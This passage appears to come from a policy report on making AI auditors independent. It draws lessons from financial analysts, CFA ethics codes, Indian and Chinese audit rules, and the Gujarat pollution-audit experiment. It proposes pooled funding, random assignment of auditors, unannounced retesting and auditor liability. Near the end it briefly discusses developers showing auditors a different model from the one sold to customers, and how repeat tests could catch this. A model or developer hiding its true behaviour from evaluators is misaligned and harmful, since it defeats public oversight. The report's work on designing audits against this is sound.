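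The pandemic complicates the comparison because it began within months of the new rules and closed restaurants across the country. It affected both groups, but the brokers that had entertained the most also had more entertaining to cut. The count of company visits includes virtual ones, which became much easier to arrange in those years. A rise in industry reports during the voting season is harder to attribute to the pandemic.

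China's star analysts made better forecasts than their colleagues even before the rules changed, so the ranking had some value. But a high rank that pays $1 million also attracts people who want to get it dishonestly, and anybody who publishes a ranking of AI auditors should expect the same.

### What the CFA exams add

The CFA programme tests knowledge more formally. To become charter holders, candidates must pass three exams, each of which takes at least 300 hours of study, and have about four years of relevant work experience. By the late 2010s, China and India had become two of the programme's largest sources of candidates. The charter is a certification, not a licence, but regulators, colleges or other certifying bodies in more than 30 countries and territories use it where no qualification is compulsory.

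CFA Institute's *Assessing the Worth of the CFA® Program (Summary)* (2018) describes a study of 9,843 American analysts, about a third of them charter holders. For each analyst, Kang, Li and Su built an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares the analyst recommended and bet against those the analyst disliked. They report that charter holders' recommendations improved by about 4.7% a year, measured as returns beyond what the market and ordinary risk would explain. Charter holders' chance of making America's best-known list of top analysts was also about two percentage points higher, an increase of nearly a fifth.

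People who choose to take hard exams may have been better analysts anyway. Kang and colleagues tried to correct for this, but an estimate as large as 4.7% a year is somewhat suspect, because professional investors work hard for much smaller advantages. The institute that sells the exams also publishes the journal in which the study appeared. *The Earnings Forecast Accuracy of Financial Analysts Who are CFA Charterholders* (Fortin and Michelson, 2006) also reports evidence that charter holders forecast earnings more accurately.

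Greater accuracy doesn't have to mean less bias. A forecaster's average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + spread²

Exams probably improve forecasts mainly by reducing their spread, not their bias. The bias is how far the forecasts are too high or too low on average, and the spread is how much they scatter around that average. Suppose an analyst's forecasts are 10% too high on average, with a spread of 8 points. The average squared error is 100 + 64, or 164. If study halves the spread to 4 points, the error falls to 116, and the analyst is more accurate but just as optimistic as before. The bias that Lai and Teo measured came from the employer's business, and a charter holder at a local bank faces the same pressure as everyone else there.

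The American study covers only analysts in the United States, so an investor in Mumbai or Shanghai can't use it to judge how much the charter is worth there. It might be worth more because basic training is scarcer, or less if the main problem is pressure from employers.

### Can a code of ethics change behaviour?

CFA charter holders must also follow a code of ethics and standards of conduct, which require them to stay independent, have a reasonable basis for their recommendations and disclose conflicts of interest. CFA Institute investigates complaints and can censure members, suspend them or revoke their charter. Losing the charter hurts someone who spent years earning it, but they can keep working as an analyst where the law doesn't require one.

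The best evidence that teaching ethics changes behaviour comes from a related profession. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied American investment advisers. In 2010 the organisers of the advisers' qualifying exam reduced its coverage of rules and ethics and added more technical material. Among advisers with the same employer, in the same place and year, those who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave firms that had a scandal, and their departures predicted future scandals.

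An exam question seems a feeble defence against greed, so the size of the effect is surprising. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and raise the psychological cost of misconduct. In the first section's inequality, the value of reputation belongs to R, but the psychological cost needs a term of its own. Call it S, the amount of money someone would give up to avoid doing what they think is wrong. An auditor then reports a problem if

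p × (L + R) + S > V

S isn't multiplied by p, because the auditor knows about the silence whether or not it is exposed. In the earlier example, keeping the client was worth $2 million and silence had an expected cost of $1.5 million, so an S of just over $0.5 million would be enough to make the auditor speak up. If the chance of exposure were 1% instead of 10%, S would have to exceed $1.85 million. Conscience can make up for moderately weak enforcement, but few people would value a clear conscience at $1.85 million.

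It is also unclear how well the result applies to analysts and auditors. Investment advisers who break a rule usually know which one. But an analyst who rates a client's shares "buy" may half believe the rating, and an auditor who accepts a doubtful figure can call the decision a matter of judgement.

China imported the international accountants' ethics code, which calls for auditors to be independent both in their own minds and in the eyes of others. China's accountants' institute writes the national version, which binds every certified accountant once the Ministry of Finance approves it. *Realizing Auditor Independence in China* (Wu and Ying, 2016) draws on 21 interviews about how this works in practice. It concludes that auditors had narrowed independence to its economic side, treating it as a commercial matter and not an ethical one.

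Wu and Ying name three causes. The first is *guanxi*, the personal connections on which much of Chinese business depends. The second is low legal risk, because for years investors could sue over false accounts only after the regulator had imposed a sanction or a court had convicted someone. The third is price competition. In 2006, 73 qualified firms shared about 1,400 listed companies. Under these pressures, auditors cut their fees, avoided qualified opinions, gave clients extra advice, and helped with the accounts they were about to audit.

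Personal ties are a particular problem for a code that relies on shame. An auditor may feel bad about keeping quiet but worse about humiliating an old classmate who is now the client's finance director. In that case S is negative, which makes silence more attractive. Rules about shareholdings don't help, because the auditor may own no shares in the client.

Twenty-one interviews can explain how auditors think, but they are too few to establish how common that thinking is. They also took place before penalties increased in 2020, which should have made legal risk more prominent. Still, the ethics code was already compulsory, so making it binding was evidently not enough.

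### Registration in India

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued its Research Analysts Regulations in September 2014, and they took effect that December. With some exceptions, people who publish research on listed shares must register, and analysts must pass an exam.

Most of the rules concern conduct that an inspector can check. Analysts may not trade a share from 30 days before they publish a report on it until five days after, or trade against their own recommendations. Employers can't base an analyst's pay on a particular banking or brokerage deal, a restriction similar to the American rule of 2002. Reports must disclose whether the analyst or the employer owns 1% or more of the company, and whether the company has recently paid them. SEBI can suspend or cancel a registration, and someone who loses it can't lawfully continue the work.

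In December 2024, SEBI made it easier to register as an analyst. It accepted a bachelor's degree as sufficient, dropped the work experience requirement, and replaced the minimum net worth with a deposit. Analysts who use AI tools must now tell their clients. Easier entry could strengthen oversight by bringing in unregistered tipsters, since the only rule they break is the one requiring registration, and SEBI can't inspect people it doesn't know about.

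Some of SEBI's best-known cases involve such people. In October 2023, it barred a social media personality who had sold trading courses and stock tips without registration, and ordered 172 million rupees (about $2 million) to be placed in a blocked account. In February 2024, SEBI issued an interim order accusing guest experts on the television channel Zee Business of giving their tips to traders before going on air. It impounded about 74 million rupees in that case.

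Neither case was about a bad forecast. A regulator can prove that someone traded before a broadcast or lacked a registration, but it can hardly prove that a "buy" rating was insincere. Registration may therefore have made Indian analysts more honest about their own trading without making them any less optimistic about their employers' clients. The rule on pay comes closest to addressing the cause of that optimism, but analysts can tell which companies their bank wants to please even if their bonuses don't depend on it.

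### Certificates for AI auditors

AI auditing already has its own exams. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) lists BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which offers a certificate in AI governance. ISACA, the professional body for people who audit computer systems, introduced an AI audit credential in 2025. BABL AI also performs audits, so it examines people who may become its competitors.

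Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. Nearly all thought some kind of certification or accreditation would help. They agreed less about who should provide it, and people from several organisations suggested that their own organisation should write the standards.

They did agree that an AI auditor needs to know how the technology works, what the law requires, and how companies manage risk. They also thought that hardly anyone has deep expertise in all three, so a team should do the work. This is a problem for a personal certificate modelled on the CFA charter, which certifies that one person knows the whole job. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialists. Readers would then need to know whether the team had the right mix of specialists, which they could only partly judge from a list of members'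 certificates.

Such certificates will also go out of date quickly. One interviewee said that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who passed an exam on chatbots would have to relearn most of the job to audit an agent. An AI auditor's certificate should therefore probably expire after a year or two, whereas a charter earned in 1995 is still useful evidence that a financial analyst can read a balance sheet.

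The interviewees were less happy with the standards that an exam would have to cover. ISO 42001, the international standard for how companies manage AI, often requires only that a company have a process. One auditor complained that a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount.

New York City's law on hiring software has the opposite problem, because it is precise about the wrong thing. It requires an independent audit that calculates an impact ratio:

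impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most-selected group

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 / 30, or 0.8. Several interviewees called the law's approach inadequate, and one pointed out that it ignores overall accuracy. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1, the perfect score, but would be useless. An auditor with every available certificate could still approve that software while following the law exactly.

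Certificates can also mislead the public. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who think somebody has already checked a product are unlikely to ask which certificate its auditor holds.

### Which codes have consequences?

The British government has begun work on a code of ethics. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 promised to bring together professional bodies and others to draft a voluntary code for people who work in AI assurance, along with a framework of the skills they need. Groves and colleagues also want the industry to develop strong professional norms. The existing codes differ mainly in what a person loses by breaking them:

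| Code or rules | Heaviest sanction for an individual | Can the person keep doing the work? |
|---|---|---|
| CFA code | Loss of the charter | Usually |
| China's code for certified accountants | Loss of the accountant's certificate | Not as a certified accountant |
| India's rules for research analysts | Loss of registration, plus penalties | No |
| ISACA's code, which covers its AI audit credential | Loss of the credential | Yes |
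| Britain's planned code for AI assurance | None announced | Yes |

Like accreditation, a voluntary code can gain force if others require it. The companies that signed the White House accord could agree to hire only auditors who follow a given code, and insurers could ask for the same. The code's owner would then need to investigate complaints and publish the outcomes, because future clients wouldn't learn of a secret reprimand.

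Drawing on India's rules, such a code could now require evaluators to disclose the money, computing credits and access they get from a developer, and ban them from trading the developer's shares around the date of a report. It could also ban evaluators' employers from tying bonuses to contract renewals, as China banned brokers from tying pay to *New Fortune*'s ranking.

Groves and colleagues make one recommendation that is in tension with this. They want standards, certificates and training to show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability, because governments are retreating from regulation. This is a sensible way to win customers, but it is close to the commercial idea of independence that Wu and Ying found in China. An auditor trained to help the client's business may find it harder to write a report that damages it.

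The analysts' record suggests that AI evaluators could also build credibility by publishing forecasts that can be scored, such as the probability that a model will cause a serious incident of a defined kind within a year. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three of 20 models have an incident. An evaluator who gave each model a 5% chance scores 0.1375, while one who said 15%, the correct rate, scores 0.1275. The first evaluator understated the danger by a factor of three but scored only slightly worse, so with six large developers it would take years to tell a good evaluator from a complacent one. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent failures would show the difference sooner.

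### Who would be the short seller?

None of the ten analysts covering Sino-Forest had recommended selling its shares. The warning came from a short seller, who needed nothing from the company and made money by being right. AI has many independent critics, including academics, journalists and users who enjoy finding flaws, but most of them don't make money by being right.

Suppose an investigation costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious hidden fault. It breaks even on average only if a discovery earns at least $2 million. If shares in a company like Sino-Forest fall by three-quarters, a short seller needs a position of about $2.7 million to earn that much. If a safety scandal lowers a large technology company's shares by 2%, the position has to be $100 million. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a damning report about one of their AI models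 might barely move the share price. Such a report could have a larger effect on a company that sells little except AI, once it is publicly traded.

Most AI critics would need someone else to pay them. A government or a group of insurers could offer a prize for showing that a developer's published safety claim is false, large enough to cover the cost of the many investigations that find nothing. Developers already pay bounties for some security flaws, but they can also decide which findings count. With an outside prize, that decision would be made by someone who has no product to defend.

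Critics paid by results will sometimes exaggerate, as short sellers do. Tests on a public model are easy to repeat, so the prize could depend on an independent team getting the same result. Critics also need legal protection, because a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue them over its terms of use.

Critics have much less evidence to examine when a developer uses a model only internally. Muddy Waters could start from the accounts and forest valuations that Sino-Forest had published, but an outsider examining an unreleased model may have only what employees are willing to reveal.

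## What changes when the audited firm no longer picks and pays the auditor?

Under licensing, exams and ethics codes, a client can still hire whichever qualified auditor it likes. Researchers removed that choice in an experiment by randomly assigning pollution auditors to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also paid the auditors from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. Something similar could work for AI, although there are far fewer auditors to assign and developers have more secrets to protect.

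### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's audits began with a lawsuit, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. In 1995, farmers sued because the state had let factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outsider. The state's pollution control board didn't have enough staff to inspect every plant itself.

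*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system whose written rules looked strict. Each audit team had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the board recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

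The plants hired and paid the auditors, and a plant that only wanted to pass had no reason to pay for laboratory tests. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300 at the time. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees because it required three visits and laboratory tests of air and water samples. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

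The board thought the audit reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry representatives then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, but the court refused.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers and the board started with all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

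Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund raised by the researchers, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The auditors knew there would be backchecks but not at which plants. In their own audit work, the colleges covered only a more polluting class of plant, so they didn't compete with the auditors they checked.

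In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged this separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000. One weakness of the formula is that errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor who overreported one pollutant and underreported another could still score well.

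### What the auditors reported

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from a boiler's chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit, and that 73% of all the plants were between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

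The auditors' reports clustered just under the limit but the backchecks didn't, which suggests that the clustering didn't come from plants aiming for that level to save money. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who hasn't measured anything can't know that a plant is very clean, and a figure just under the limit is a safe guess that attracts little attention.

Duflo and colleagues found the same problem across the pollutants they studied:

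| Share of readings within the legal limit (approximate) | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backcheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The researchers used this difference of 29 percentage points to measure false reporting. It fell by 23 points, or about 80%, under the new system. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of assigned auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

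Most of the false readings probably came from the auditors. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single disagreement between an auditor and a backcheck proves little, but random variation should make the backcheck lower about as often as higher and can't explain a large gap in one direction. Advance notice could explain one, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters for the day, so even an honest auditor would record less pollution than a surprise visitor. But plants in both groups had this notice, and the gap nearly disappeared where the auditor was assigned.

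### The same firms wrote different reports

Auditors volunteered for the new system, so it might have attracted the more honest ones. Suppose honest auditors always report 60% of readings as within the limit and lenient auditors always report 90%. If honest auditors were more likely to sign up, the two groups of plants would get different reports even though no auditor had changed its behaviour.

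Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. The difference across all firms was about the same, at 15 points, so a change in the mix of firms doesn't seem to explain the result.

The comparison also counts against the explanations that the extra income let firms buy better equipment or that taking part in a study made them more careful. Either change should also have improved their reports on the plants that hired them. Comparing each firm's readings with the backchecks gives weaker evidence, because there were far fewer backchecks. That estimate is in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

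These firms already had the skills and certificates to write an accurate report, and did so more often when the plant wasn't paying them, so a harder exam would probably have made little difference. The comparison is between firms, however, and a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the assigned plants. Even then, the firm would have known how to do the work properly and chosen where to do it.

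### Which part of the package mattered?

The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, flat fees, backchecks and bonuses separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weak without the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks. If the fee didn't cover the measurements, an assigned auditor would still have to skip some.

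Higher pay alone can't have been enough. The flat fee was about 21,000 rupees more than plants usually paid, but the researchers estimate that travelling to a plant, taking samples and analysing them cost 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing results. A higher fee helps only if auditors expect to lose it when they get caught. In the earlier reporting inequality, random assignment lowered V, the value of pleasing the client, and backchecks raised p, the chance of exposure.

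Some evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When bonuses began, it rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But at the start of the year bonuses began, the researchers also reassigned auditors and showed them how the accuracy formula scored their earlier readings. Seeing their scores may have made auditors more careful, regardless of the bonus.

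Backchecks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent backcheck at one of their plants, but a recent backcheck made no difference under the new system, where auditors already expected them. This comparison was not randomised either, but the result is consistent with auditors responding to the chance of getting caught.

### Did the factories pollute less?

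About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Plants with assigned auditors polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

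The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often remained over the limit. Plants slightly over the limit cut less because they had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

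A few extremely dirty plants make the estimated fall in pollution larger. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they saw no reason to think those readings were mistaken, since the plants had long records of violations. They roughly estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, against $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but call these numbers far from definitive.

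Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because they went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. If nobody acts on an AI audit, an independent auditor may produce a more accurate report without changing the developer's behaviour.

### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission, which they didn't get until 2015. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who audits a plant. Industries still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. A plant can therefore no longer choose its auditor or bargain over the fee.

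As of 2019, however, the board had not introduced on-site backchecks, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thinks the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of the existing auditors.

Leaving out backchecks is a serious omission. Someone who only reads the report can spot a missing page, but not a plausible number that nobody measured. An assigned auditor can collect the full fee without visiting the plant, or sell the plant a good result. Random assignment makes that sale harder to arrange but doesn't prevent it. The 80% fall in false reports came from a system with backchecks, so it is a poor guide to what Gujarat's reform has achieved.

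The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. They had no system of outside auditors to reform, and in 2019 the rules still allowed their plants to certify themselves.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that adopt part of the Gujarat system. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random, and rule 14 leaves fees to later guidelines. But under rule 3, an auditor's tasks also include audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company behind the project. Unless the guidelines settle which rule takes priority, a company might argue that it can still choose its own auditor. Auditors have the power to enter a site and take samples only when the government assigns the audit.

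The scheme has been slow to start. In March 2026 the ministry put the National Productivity Council in charge of certifying and registering auditors, but on 26 May the council's website still listed the application forms as available soon. Ten days later, in *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), the environment minister described the audits as mandatory. The council belongs to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, which also promotes the industries the auditors will examine. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

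### Would rotation be enough?

Mandatory rotation forces a client to change auditors after a fixed period. It is a milder reform because the client still chooses each new auditor. Three former SEC chairmen supported it when Congress was rewriting the audit rules in 2002, but Congress left it out.

Rotation reduces what an auditor can earn by pleasing one client. If a client pays v a year and the auditor has k years left, the auditor can lose at most k × v by reporting a problem. In the final year, it has no future fees from that client to protect. But it will soon need a replacement client, and a reputation for leniency helps it find one. If every client must change auditors every three years, more clients are also looking for a lenient auditor at any time.

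Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years with the same firm, yet false reporting was still widespread. Rotation wasn't enough to prevent it, though we can't tell whether it helped a little without comparing a similar system that had no limit.

Rotation also wastes some of what auditors learn about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where this knowledge takes a lot of work to acquire, as with a large company's books. Suppose an AI auditor needs four months to learn how a developer's systems work. An auditor replaced every year would spend a third of its time learning, but one with a three-year assignment would spend only a ninth. A fixed term of about three years, which the developer can't shorten or renew, would keep most of the knowledge without giving the auditor a reason to please the developer to keep the contract.

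### Who could pay AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to alternatives to payment by the developer. At present, the money comes from a mixture of philanthropy and the developers themselves. Each alternative would create new incentives:

| Who pays | Main attraction | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | The developer can shop for a lenient insurer |
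| A fund run by a regulator | No single developer controls the fee | Politicians can cut the budget or favour national champions |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | They want to know whether the product works | Each hopes that another customer will pay |
| An industry-wide levy | It spreads the cost | Developers may control the body that spends it |

They find insurers and regulators the most promising, because both have more reason than a developer to want an accurate report. But they say there is little evidence, and they recommend research rather than a particular model.

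Insurers and customers have limited reason to pay for audits of public risks. For these audits, the best starting point seems to be a levy on developers, paid into a fund that neither developers nor auditors control. No developer could then reward an auditor for a favorable report or punish one for a harsh report. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy, so the fund needs a formula that fixes its income for several years.

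With a fund, evaluators would still depend on developers for access. Developers should therefore have to give the same access to any auditor the fund assigns, and agree to the terms before they know which auditor it will be. India's national rules similarly give government-assigned auditors the right to enter the site and collect evidence.

### Assigning auditors when there are only a few

Gujarat's researchers had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time for nonprofits and government institutes. Their organisations also specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests models for deception, Transluce examines their internal workings, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Random assignment could send SecureBio to test for deception, and the resulting audit would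 be independent but not very useful.

The fund could instead draw a lead auditor at random from organisations that know how to run an audit, and let it hire the specialists it needs. Brundage and colleagues also suggest subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary breadth. The developer should have no say over the specialists, because it could use them to regain the influence it lost over the lead auditor.

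Suppose four organisations qualify to lead a developer's audit. One helped the developer design its safeguards and another has just finished a term as its auditor, so only two remain. The developer can guess its next auditor half the time, but it matters more that an auditor's last report has no effect on the draw. That is still true of a random draw between two candidates, as long as developers can't get an auditor removed from the list.

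A panel of experts could make better matches than a lottery, because it could choose the organisation that best understands a developer's technology. But developers would lobby the panel, and it might stop choosing auditors who had upset them. A lottery among organisations that have already shown their competence would sometimes pick a less expert auditor, but it would leave less room for favouritism. With so few candidates, it would be reasonable to let a developer object to one for a stated conflict of interest and have the fund publish its decision.

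The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations including METR, Transluce and RAND founded in December 2025, could help draw up the first list of auditors. It shouldn't have the final say, because existing auditors benefit from keeping competitors out.

### Repeating the tests

Gujarat's unfinished reform suggests that backchecks are easy to leave for later, so an AI fund should pay for them from the start. A second team would rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on a preserved copy of the model. If the first auditor has falsified k tests and the second team repeats a random 20% of them, the chance that it repeats at least one false test is about

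1 − 0.8ᵏ

The chance of detection is 20% if the auditor falsified one test, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Repeating even a small sample of tests therefore makes it risky to invent many results, but an auditor who falsifies a single crucial one will usually escape. The second team should always repeat the tests that matter most to the conclusion and choose the rest of its sample at random.

A hundred runs of a test may be too few to show a real difference. Suppose the first auditor reports that a model gave dangerous instructions in 1% of attempts, and the second team finds 3%. With 100 attempts each, that is one failure against three, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts each, it is 10 failures against 30, which would rarely happen if the true rates were the same.

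Backchecks should also be unannounced. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor would visit but not when the colleges would come. An AI developer could give its auditor a well-behaved model and sell customers a different one. To test for this, the second team could run the same tests through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface. A tool like this could help the team check whether the developer had changed the model between the two rounds of tests.

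Gujarat's accuracy bonus would need changing for AI audits. The pollution auditors had a fixed list of things to measure, so agreement with the backcheck was a good sign of accuracy. An AI auditor's worst mistake may be missing a danger it never thought to test for. If pay depended on agreement, the auditor and the backcheck team would both have a reason to run familiar tests rather than look for new problems. The backcheck team should spend part of its time searching for problems the auditor missed, and the fund should pay extra to whichever team finds a serious problem that others can reproduce.

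Repeat tests also need a precise claim to check, but Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague. A developer could start by stating how often a safeguard fails on a defined kind of request, and two teams could then each measure that rate.

### Expertise, secrecy and cost

The most practical objection is that an assigned auditor may know less than the one a developer would have chosen. Some developers pick evaluators for their skill, and a lottery could replace a strong team with a mediocre one. The fund can reduce this risk by setting a high standard for joining the list, but the list will then be short. The fund could also let existing evaluators keep doing research inside the companies, and use the lottery only for the audit whose conclusion the public relies on. Steady income from the fund would also let auditors train new staff before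 winning a contract, which is hard when work comes one client at a time.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where there was little reason to steal a dye works' pollution readings. An AI auditor might move from one developer to its closest rival within a few years, and a second team lets more people see confidential material. Large accounting firms already audit competing companies by separating their staff, and AI auditors could do the same. The second team often only needs to run the model, not copy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse documents for the auditor when they are too sensitive to share, although somebody would then have to check that the developer hadn't influenced the output.

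Secrecy also makes a worldwide list of auditors unlikely. Brundage and colleagues cite Chinese rules on moving important data abroad and American restrictions on giving some countries access to AI technology. China and the United States would probably need separate funds, and could at best agree to use the same tests.

The cost seems manageable by comparison. Suppose a fund employs 300 people at $500,000 each, including computing and security. That comes to $150 million a year, or $25 million for each of six developers if they share it equally. If the developers' combined AI revenue were $100 billion, a 0.15% levy would cover it. Testing the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so the actual cost could be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with that revenue.

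In Gujarat, the new fee was nearly twice the old average price, mainly because the old price didn't cover a full set of measurements. A developer that complains about the cost of a pooled audit may be comparing it with a less thorough audit. Small companies have more reason to complain, and Brundage and colleagues worry that some might abandon a product if they had to pay for an audit. A levy based on revenue would charge them little, and the fund could still pay for a full audit if one of them built a dangerous model.

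## Does the threat of damages make auditors more careful?

A fund that assigns and pays AI auditors would give them less reason to please developers, but it wouldn't by itself punish careless work. The threat of damages might, because a court can order an auditor to compensate people who lost money by relying on a bad report. This raises the penalty L in the reporting inequality. Chinese investors rarely won such orders until the late 2010s. When courts began to hold audit firms liable for investors' whole losses, other auditors seem to have become slightly more cautious. The threat would be harder to apply to AI auditors, because a court would have no agreed standard of careful work to judge them by.

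### Who can sue, and for how much?

A company can sue its auditor for breach of contract. Investors have no contract with the auditor, so they need a securities law that lets them sue, or a general law of negligence that covers them. They typically have to show that the accounts were wrong, that they relied on the accounts, that the error caused their loss, and that the auditor was at fault. Hardly any investors can prove they read the audit report before buying a share, and the share price may have fallen because the whole market did.

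*Research on the Civil Liability of Accounting Firms in Securities Misrepresentation Cases*, by a team at China's Central University of Finance and Economics, explains that Chinese law presumes an auditor is at fault unless the auditor proves otherwise. Courts compare the auditor's work with the auditing standards, which set out what an ordinary competent accountant should do. An auditor who followed the standards but still missed a fraud should owe no damages.

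How much a careless auditor owes depends on how the law divides the loss. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame. Under joint liability, investors can collect the whole loss from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the rest from the others. ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, gives an example in which a court finds a thieving employee 80% responsible, a software company 10% and the auditor 10%. The employee can't pay much and the software company no longer exists, so under joint liability the auditor has to cover the whole loss.

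Accountants dislike this rule. The Hong Kong Institute of CPAs' *A Case for Professional Liability Reform in Hong Kong* complains that plaintiffs sue defendants with "deep pockets" rather than those most to blame. But under proportionate liability, the victims in ICAEW's example, who did nothing wrong, would lose the other 90%.

The two rules also give auditors different reasons to be careful. Suppose an auditor is deciding whether to do some extra checks that cost c. If it cares only about damages, it will do them if

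q × s × a × D > c

Here q is the chance that the checks would catch a fraud the auditor would otherwise miss, s is the chance that investors then sue and collect, a is the share of the damages the auditor pays, and D is the investors' loss. Suppose the checks cost $0.5 million, q is 1% and D is $200 million. If investors always collect the whole loss from the auditor, skipping the checks costs the auditor $2 million on average, so it does them. If investors collect in only one case in ten, the expected cost falls to $0.2 million and the auditor skips them. The same happens if investors always collect but proportionate liability limits the auditor's share to 10%.

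Joint liability can partly make up for courts that rarely hear cases against auditors, but it does so by ruining the few who get caught. An auditor also can't pay more than it has. If the chance of being held liable is 1%, a firm with $5 million in assets and no insurance expects to lose only $50,000 by skipping the checks, however much investors lose.

### Twenty years with few lawsuits

For a long time, s was close to zero in China. In 2001 the magazine *Caijing* exposed a fraud at the company Yinguangxia, and investors wanted compensation. *Joint and several liability, litigation preconditions and audit quality* recounts how the Supreme People's Court responded that September by telling lower courts to temporarily stop accepting such cases, because neither the law nor the courts were ready for them.

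In January 2002 the court let investors sue over false statements, but only after the CSRC had punished someone for them. It also ruled out class actions, in which one case covers everyone who suffered the same harm. A year later it let investors sue audit firms too, and made the firms jointly liable if they knew, or should have known, that the accounts were false. But when the Yinguangxia case ended in 2005, the auditor paid nothing. The next year a court held a small audit firm, Hualun, liable over a fraud at the company Lantian, but eight defendants shared the damages of about 5.4 million yuan (under $1 million).

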